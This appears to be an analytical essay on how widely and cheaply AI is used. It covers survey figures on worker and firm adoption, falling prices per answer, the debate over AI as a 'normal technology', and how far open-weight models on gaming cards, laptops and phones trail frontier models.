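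The economists now publish a quarterly series, which The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that involved generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that assisted hours were about 14.5% of a weekly user's working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026, if users work about as many hours as everyone else. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from additional users, and only about a quarter from heavier use. The average time saved per weekly user barely changed, from 5.7% of working hours in 2024 to 5.6% in 2026. New users are probably less enthusiastic than the first ones were, so experienced users may be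 saving more time even though the average hasn't risen.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, studied which tasks people use generative AI for. In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which they did and which they did with generative AI. The share of workers using AI was above 20% in four out of five occupations but above 70% in only one out of six. For individual tasks, the share was above 20% in two out of five and never above 70%. It was at least 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks, according to a short St. Louis Fed column on the same data, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

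The economists also compared actual use with published scores that predict which occupations AI can help most. Depending on the score, these explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or modest technical skills. People with a lot of autonomy in their jobs used it more than predicted.

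### Firms and countries

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. The share using it rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Earlier results are not comparable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company whose accountants used a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so part of the rise from 5.4% in early 2024 to 22% in 2026 comes from the change in wording.

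The figure for firms is much lower than the 39% of workers who use generative AI each week. Many firms are small, and a survey that counts each firm once gives a ten-person shop the same weight as a bank. Workers also use chatbots that their employers never bought. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, chief executive of the storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when employees who disliked their company's software signed up for web services on their own.

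In 2025, Epoch AI used payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company, to estimate that almost 40% of American businesses paid for AI. A simple S-curve fitted to those data reached about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers may be early adopters, and the Census figures suggest that they are. The 80% forecast is also fragile because early data cannot show where adoption will level off, as was the case with early surveys of smartphone ownership.

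People in the United States and Europe can use mostly the same chatbots on similar phones, so access can't easily explain differences in adoption between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps between the US and Europe and among European countries. Differences in workers' characteristics and in the mix of firms account for an important share of these gaps. Adoption also varies with how firms manage their staff, and is higher where they actively encourage staff to use AI. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that surveys of workers put the US ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead.

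### The falling price of an answer

Each answer from a model in a data centre costs money to produce, so a chatbot can be free only if answers are cheap or someone other than the user pays. Developers usually charge businesses by the token. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely between tasks.

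The price of a token can be a poor guide to the price of an answer. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they reply. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes five times as many tokens, the answer is only half as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted the equation

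$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\left(\frac{Y}{1-Y}\right) + \beta_2 t$$

where Y is the share of questions the model answered correctly and t is the time in years. The second term accounts for the higher price of better models, so β₂ measures how fast the price of a given score changes. The price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ each year. A β₂ of −1.6 means a fivefold annual fall, and −2.3 means a tenfold one.

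Their result, a price decline of 5 to 10 times a year, applies to models at the frontier of price and quality, those that no earlier model beat on both. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. It also depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which providers are less able to mark up because anyone can offer them, and divided the result by the fall in hardware prices. This left a price decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

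If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a task that costs a dollar today will cost 10 to 20 cents in a year and 1 to 4 cents in two. A capability that only businesses can afford at first could therefore plausibly be free to everyone a couple of years later. This forecast is for a fixed capability, however, and the newest models have not been getting cheaper to use. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running a benchmark on then-current models stayed flat or rose, because people wanted better answers and the better models were larger and reasoned for longer. On some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, cost thousands of dollars.

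Providers handle this by rationing. Epoch AI reports that free users in 2025 mostly got weaker models, or a small allowance of the best ones. By its count, the share of ChatGPT users who paid fell from 5.5% in January 2024 (6 million of 110 million) to 4% in April 2025 (20 million of 500 million). ChatGPT's paid plan started at $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is eight times the price of GSMA's hypothetical $30 smartphone. Anyone can therefore use a good chatbot, but access to the best available one is much more limited. A developer may also withhold its best model from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

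### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known argument that this access will change the economy slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide a technology's path into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which use grows, and it may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws. In his slides for a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who build simple apps with it are the early adopters.

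Each stage takes time for its own reasons. Developers need time to turn a capable model into a reliable product, people need time to learn to use it well, and organisations need longer to rearrange their work around it. Progress is slowest where mistakes can kill or ruin people, because regulators, insurers and courts demand evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

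They add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't holding up the work. Earlier software has already automated much of what was easy to automate, and the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. In law, faster drafting may just mean that both sides file more documents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that better models won't remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the models. They accept that capabilities may continue to advance rapidly, but still expect the effects to be gradual. They distinguish access from use with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". One of their examples is that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

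In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically chose a reasoning model when a question seemed to need one. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models then rose dramatically, though users had not learned anything new or changed their habits. A provider that controls the service can sometimes remove a barrier for hundreds of millions of people with one design decision, which a PC maker could not do.

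### Replies, and the figures for 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that safety concerns will keep people from using AI for long. Critics who share this view often point out that many doctors and other professionals already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of this use is mundane. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

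Data on how much text the models process suggest a much faster change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's systems handled 50 times as many tokens in October 2024 as in November 2023. The number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled in that time, so Epoch AI estimates that tokens per user may have risen up to 20-fold. Longer answers could account for part of the increase, and Altman didn't say whether he counted the text users send, the text the models write, or both.

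Token counts and hours of AI use can diverge further as AI systems do more work alone. A programmer who spends two minutes giving an AI agent a task may report very little time using AI, even if the agent does a day's work. The survey figure of 6.3% of hours could therefore understate how much work AI does. But workers' estimates of time saved should capture some of that work, and they have risen only from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours.

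Another reply is that more capable AI will need less adaptation from its users. A system that can read a company's documents and ask sensible questions would fit into existing work more like a new colleague than like new machinery. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, raises the related possibility that an AI trained to a very high level in some tasks may acquire general skills and need less real-world feedback to become good at others. If so, each generation of AI would not have to spread through the economy before the next could improve. The 2026 data can't settle this, because they describe systems that still need a good deal of supervision.

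Using the first estimates from the Bick survey, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes the passage at length. The gap between the share of adults and the share of work hours is still wide in 2026, and estimates of how long it will stay wide depend on the assumed shape of the growth. The table extends each measure to 50%, first in a straight line and then along an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

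| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | 50% on a straight line | 50% on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI each week | 28.2%, third quarter of 2024 | 39.2%, second quarter of 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Firms using AI | 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 4.1%, third quarter of 2024 | 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 | 2061 | 2036 |

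Two points per measure are far too few for a forecast, and any of these quantities may never reach 50%. The last row is consistent with either a decade or a generation, so we can't yet use the data to confirm or refute the normal-technology view's timescale of "decades". The dates for workers and firms are much closer, and those for workers barely depend on the choice of curve.

The task survey is better evidence about the barriers. Use is low in care work and other jobs where someone is liable for mistakes, and the journal version of the Bick study found that a firm's climate and policies play an important role in adoption. Both findings support Narayanan and Kapoor. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because use also varies widely among people who do almost the same work under the same laws. In most tasks, some workers use AI, but fewer than half do.

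Bick and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from learning. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and workers whose jobs include a task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. People may put in the time and effort to learn AI once, for something clearly worthwhile, and then find further uses with little extra effort. If that is right, hours of use will keep rising for years even if the models stop improving. Staff cuts are a poor early sign of this growing use. In *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, a July 2026 St. Louis Fed report on firms in the central United States, most firms expected AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year, though many expected to need different skills.

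## Frontier AI models matched on one gaming graphics card

The company that runs a chatbot can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Running a model at home avoids these risks, but the model's parameters must be public and fit on the computer. A study that Epoch AI published in August 2025 found that models that meet these conditions on a single top gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The top card at the time was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost up to $2,500.

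### Which models fit

A graphics card runs a model quickly only if the whole model fits in the card's own memory. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit quantization, which in practice takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The card also needs space for a cache of the text the model is working on, and for other software. The calculations below use gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than the gigabytes manufacturers advertise.

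| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised memory | 24 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| The same in gibibytes | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Cache for about 8,000 tokens | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Other software | 2 | 2 |
| Left for the model | 13.8 | 21.2 |
| Parameters that fit | about 27 billion | about 42 billion |

Epoch AI used rounded limits of 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the best gaming card and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it.

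The allowance of 8,000 tokens is tight for reasoning models, which can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI puts the cache for an answer of that length at 15 gibibytes, which leaves room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model would not fit unless its user compressed the cache or moved part of the model to the computer's slower main memory. The benchmark scores also come mostly from outside testers, who presumably ran the models at higher precision than 4 bits. For both reasons, someone at home would probably get somewhat worse results than the study implies.

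### How Epoch AI read off the lag

For each of four tests, Epoch AI compared two groups of models. The frontier group contains every model that had the highest score of any model when it came out. The card-sized group contains the best open-weight models within the size limit. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and averaged the distance between the lines. If the frontier's score at time t is $a_F + b_F t$ and the card-sized models' score is $a_C + b_C t$, the lag at a score s is

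$$\text{lag}(s) = \frac{s - a_C}{b_C} - \frac{s - a_F}{b_F}$$

MMLU-Pro covers more academic subjects than GPQA Diamond, the science test. On LM Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score.

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
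| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which partly explains why it agrees with them. LM Arena is the only one of the four based on user preferences, and its lag is about five months longer than the others'.

On LM Arena, card-sized models also improved faster than the frontier from 2023 to 2025, by an average of 125 points a year compared with 80. In August 2025 the best card-sized model in the data had a rating of 1,382 and the best model of any size had 1,461. If both trends continued, a model on one gaming card would match the best data-centre models in less than two years, but this is unlikely because developers can apply the same improvements to larger models.

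OpenAI's o1 and EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model from the South Korean company LG, are one matched pair. o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE scored 74% in July 2025, a little over seven months later. One percentage point on this test is about two questions, so it is fair to call the scores equal. The two models were also close on MMLU-Pro (84% and 82%) and on the Artificial Analysis index (52 and 51). But the frontier had advanced by then, as xAI's Grok 4, released six days before EXAONE, scored 87% on GPQA Diamond.

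### The open-weight lag for models of any size

For a capability to reach a gaming card, someone has to publish an open-weight model that has it, and someone has to make such a model small enough to run on the card. Researchers have measured the first step much more often.

Epoch AI's early estimate of the lag was 5 to 22 months. It later switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Using this index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026.

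These averages are short partly because the rule for a match is lenient. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better, so an open-weight model can count as a match even if its score is slightly lower. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 rises from four months to six. A rough calculation gives a similar lag of about seven months, since the average gap in 2026 was 8 points and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

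Other measurements mostly give longer lags too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The blog post *How far behind are open models* (2026) records how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest results.

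| Source | Models or period | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
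| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns that this result can't be extended to other capabilities and doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In the blog post's trend, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. So it is unclear whether the overall lag is getting longer or shorter.

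Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, trails closed models by a different amount on almost every scale. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares it with earlier closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI row below is based on Epoch AI's published scores.

| Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
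|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| ECI | between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7 to 8 months |

Headlines about open-weight models catching up tend to cite the most favourable test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its ranking in front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the same model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Its ECI score puts it four to five months behind.

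### Why the lag is short

Developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The small model learns from worked solutions that it could not have produced itself. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model far too large for a gaming card, along with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek built one of these on Qwen2.5 32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released four months earlier. The ordinary chat version scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek's distilled version scored 62% with the same number of parameters. Distillation is also a reason to expect some lag to remain, because the larger model has to exist first.

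Small models also learn from much more data than they used to. Epoch AI finds that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much as is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which researchers derived in a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. But a developer who also cares about the cost of running the model has good reason to train a smaller one for longer.

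Owners of gaming cards benefit from this work only because large companies release their models for free. Epoch AI's group of models that fit on one card includes some from Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek has raised billions, according to Axios. Epoch AI also says that open-weight developers have scaled up their models about as fast as closed developers have.

Larger card memory helped less. The step from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the size limit 1.4-fold, and these cards came out more than two years apart. Models have shrunk much faster than that, as three models with almost the same ECI score show:

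| Model | Released | Parameters | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | March 2025 | not public | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (open-weight) | July 2025 | 235 billion | 144.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (open-weight) | April 2026 | 35 billion | 145.0 |

An open-weight model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro after about four months, but its parameters would have filled the memory of four RTX 5090s. Almost nine months later, Alibaba reached the same score with a model about one-seventh the size, which fits on one card. Gaming cards improve little in nine months, so nearly all of the drop from four cards to one came from better models.

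### A newer estimate for one card

The same three models can also be used to update the August 2025 study. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro after about 12.5 months, slightly longer than the longest of the four lags in that study. Its ECI score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the lag could be roughly 10 to 15 months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, matched the company's o1-mini from 11 months earlier.

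Two models are limited evidence, and some good small models have no ECI score. Still, for a broad range of skills, a year looks like a better estimate of the lag than six months.

### How much a match on benchmarks is worth

*Benchmark tuning.* A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training on similar questions, or by accident if the test's questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models* finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, which suggests that open-weight developers do this more than closed developers.

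The private tests could also overstate the lag for other reasons. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its models' scores. Even so, the post's guess is that the lag is longer on real work than on the private tests, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

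The performance of small models can be especially uneven across tests. Hunyuan-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done in October 2024. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, compared with 77% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was only about level with Claude 2.1 from November 2023. Its lag is 9 months or 20, depending on the test. Tuning may explain part of this difference, but a small model also has less room to store facts, and MMLU-Pro covers more subjects.

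As scores approach 100%, a test stops separating good models from better ones. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best MMLU-Pro score rose from 84% to 87%, while the Artificial Analysis index rose from 52 to 69. A model small enough to run on one gaming card that scored 85% on MMLU-Pro would look almost equal to GPT-5 but could be much worse.

The same thing may have happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for two tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and two leading American models scored 83.8% and 83.6%. On ExploitBench, where models have to build working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

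*Long tasks.* Most benchmarks in these studies require a single answer, while much of the economic value of recent models comes from working alone for hours. AISI's long simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results of its 70 short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

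AISI's two open-weight models were also far too large for a gaming card. Smaller models would probably do worse, and a long task fills the cache, which already takes up much of the card's memory. Some programmers still find small models useful. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* who also has Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes prefers a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, because having to supervise it closely keeps him familiar with his own code.

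A model that matches a frontier model's benchmark scores is not necessarily as useful. R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores within about four months, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they consider the newer open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

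### Dependence on companies that publish weights

The lag depends partly on whether companies choose to publish their models' weights. If every developer stopped publishing them, the open-weight lag would grow by about a month each month, however much hardware improved. Some developers already withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba publishes many of its smaller models but has offered several of its strongest, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as an online service. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026.

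Concern about misuse could make this more common. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The restriction seems to have been temporary, since in October Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking. But a two-month delay would make a six-month lag a third longer.

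AISI points out that developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once they have published it, and that other people can copy it, pass it on and remove its safeguards. A change of policy would therefore slow the spread of new capabilities but wouldn't recall those already released.

### Who has such a card

Few households own an RTX 5090 or anything close to it. Epoch AI's study does not estimate how many do, but the price rules out most people. Before the memory shortage of 2026, the card cost $2,500, as much as ten years of ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan, and its owner still needed a desktop computer. AMD's $270 RX 7600 is closer to what an ordinary gamer buys, but it has a quarter of the memory.

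Epoch AI's finding therefore applies mainly to hobbyists, researchers and small firms, who can run a model privately and modify it as they like. Most other people would have to run a local model on a laptop or a phone.

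## AI models on laptops and phones

Like a gaming card, a laptop or phone can run only models that fit in its memory. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read that memory, limits how fast those models generate text.

### Memory and writing speed

A model with N parameters stored at b bits each takes up N × b / 8 bytes. To write one token, the processor has to read all the parameters the model uses for that token, which puts a ceiling on its speed:

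$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

At exactly 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 35 gigabytes. The usual file is closer to 40 gigabytes because a popular 4-bit format keeps the most sensitive parameters at 6 bits, as Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*. The M4 Max, the chip in Apple's top laptop from late 2024 to early 2026, reads 546 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 546/40, or about 14, tokens per second with this model. Actual speeds are 8 to 12 tokens per second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

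Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. Vinjam and Narukulla (2026) calculate in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* that it could generate about 90 tokens per second with a model of this size. Data centres also serve many users at once, so each time the chip reads the parameters it generates a token for every user in the batch, while a laptop with one user generates only one.

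Phone makers seldom advertise memory bandwidth, but a minimum can be calculated from how fast a phone writes text with a given model. Google released Gemma 4 E4B, an open-weight model for phones, in April 2026. Google DeepMind lists 8 billion parameters, of which 4.5 billion do the main calculations and the rest are in lookup tables. The download page, *gemma 4 E4B it litert lm*, lists the main parameters at 2.24 gigabytes, almost exactly 4 bits each. According to Google's *Gemma 4* documentation, an iPhone 17 Pro writes 25 tokens per second with this model, so its memory must deliver at least 25 × 2.24, or 56, gigabytes per second. That is about a tenth of the M4 Max's bandwidth. At that bandwidth, the 70-billion-parameter model would write 1.4 tokens per second, even if the phone had the 40 gigabytes of memory needed to hold it.

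The theoretical maximum speed can be well above the real speed, especially for small models. For an M4 Max running E4B, the maximum is 244 tokens per second, but Google measured 101.

Bandwidth limits writing much more than reading, since a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass through its parameters. On a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra running E4B, the graphics unit reads a prompt 6.6 times as fast as the main processor does, but writes only 1.2 times as fast. The trillions of operations per second advertised for AI chips are therefore a poor guide to writing speed. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested a small accelerator rated at 40 trillion, and it wrote 6.9 tokens per second with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

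Long conversations slow a model down because, for each new token, the processor must also read the cache of all earlier tokens. On recent top MacBooks, speed falls by 30% to 50% after about 10,000 tokens, according to the Hugging Face article. Software can raise the maximum speed. With multi-token prediction, the model drafts several tokens with little computation and checks them in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. Google reports that this makes text generation up to 2.2 times as fast on phone graphics processors. Its figure of 25 tokens per second for the iPhone appears not to include this gain.

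### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 128 experts, of which it uses eight at a time, and one more that it always uses. In total, it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token.

A mixture-of-experts design helps most on a laptop with a lot of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters in 63 gigabytes but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so it reads about 2.7 gigabytes for each token. The Hugging Face article reports 40 to 60 tokens per second on an M4 Max. That is about a quarter of the limit set by memory bandwidth, but still about five times as fast as the smaller 70-billion-parameter model. The design also saves energy. Ehsani and colleagues found that, on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts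 model with 7 billion parameters used about as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 to 2 billion.

The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory a model needs, because the model may use any of its experts next. Gemma 4 26B A4B reads slightly fewer parameters per token than E4B, so a phone with enough memory could run it at a similar speed. The 26B model scores 82% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 59% for E4B. But it takes up 14 gigabytes, which is more memory than phones have available.

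### Two years on a laptop with 128 gigabytes

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at each of five dates. A model had to fit in memory with an acceptable degree of quantization and generate at least 5 tokens per second. The article measures quality with a single version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is also one of the four tests in Epoch AI's gaming-card study.

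| Date | Model chosen | Parameters (used per token) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion (all) | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion (all) | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion (all) | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 47 |

The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from the M3 Max to the M5 Max, while its memory bandwidth rose by about half, from 400 to 614 gigabytes per second.

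The March 2025 entry breaks the article's rule, since the Qwen model from the previous autumn was still available and scored higher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from R1 in January 2025, would also have fit and may have been better than either. Progress was therefore probably steadier than it appears in the table.

The article concludes that local intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. The calculation is correct, since a rise from 10 to 47 in 24 months is 2.23 doublings. But doublings are meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, such as bytes or dollars. A score of zero on this index does not mean zero intelligence, and a model can get some points on a multiple-choice test by guessing. If the index gave every model 10 extra points, the same progress would be a rise from 20 to 57, and the doubling time would be 16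 months. With 5 fewer points for every model, it would be 8 months.

One could equally measure progress by the points that the models missed, which fell from 90 to 53. At that rate they halve every 31 months, which is slower than Moore's law. The claimed rate, a doubling every 10.7 months, cannot last long in any case, because the index has a maximum of 100. The article extrapolates it to a score of roughly 75 by May 2027, but the correct extrapolation is 102.

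The scores also come from full-precision versions that ran in data centres. The article estimates that 4-bit versions of ordinary models score 1 to 3 points lower and that DeepSeek V4 Flash loses slightly more. A volunteer fitted that model into 80.8 gigabytes by storing most of its parameters at about 2 bits. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 at full precision and needs only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it may well be the better model on a laptop.

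These corrections are small compared with the rise from 10 to 47. In two years, the best model for this laptop went from doing poorly on almost every part of the index to earning nearly half the points. Qwen3.6 27B also takes up less than half as much memory as Llama 3 70B did.

Few people own the newest top MacBook. In Google's tests, a Windows laptop with Intel's Lunar Lake chip wrote 25 tokens per second with E4B, no faster than the iPhone. If it read memory at the same rate while running the larger Qwen3.6 27B, it would write about 4 tokens per second. That model reasons at length before it answers, and an answer that used 20,000 tokens would take over an hour, compared with at least eight minutes on the MacBook.

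### Intelligence per watt

Benchmark questions are often harder than the questions people ask chatbots. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested local models on about a million queries, half of them real prompts sent to ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,000 came from two knowledge benchmarks. The researchers, mostly from Stanford University, ran more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, on chips ranging from Apple's M4 Max to Nvidia's data-centre processors.

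For reasoning and knowledge questions, a local model succeeded if its answer matched the known one. For chat prompts, an AI judge compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large model, and counted a win or a tie as success. Qwen3-235B was the best open-weight model of its time but not the best model overall, though the researchers call this a comparison with frontier models.

| Year | Best local model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
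|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 |

The starting point may be too low. The paper names the 2023 model as "Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1", the version not trained to follow instructions. If the researchers used that version, it would have done badly on chat prompts for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge.

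Saad-Falcon and colleagues' main measure, intelligence per watt, is the success rate divided by the average power the chip draws. It rose 5.3-fold in two years, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The first factor is the ratio of the success rates, 71.3 to 23.2. The second is the fall in power, from about 293 watts to 171 by the figures in the table.

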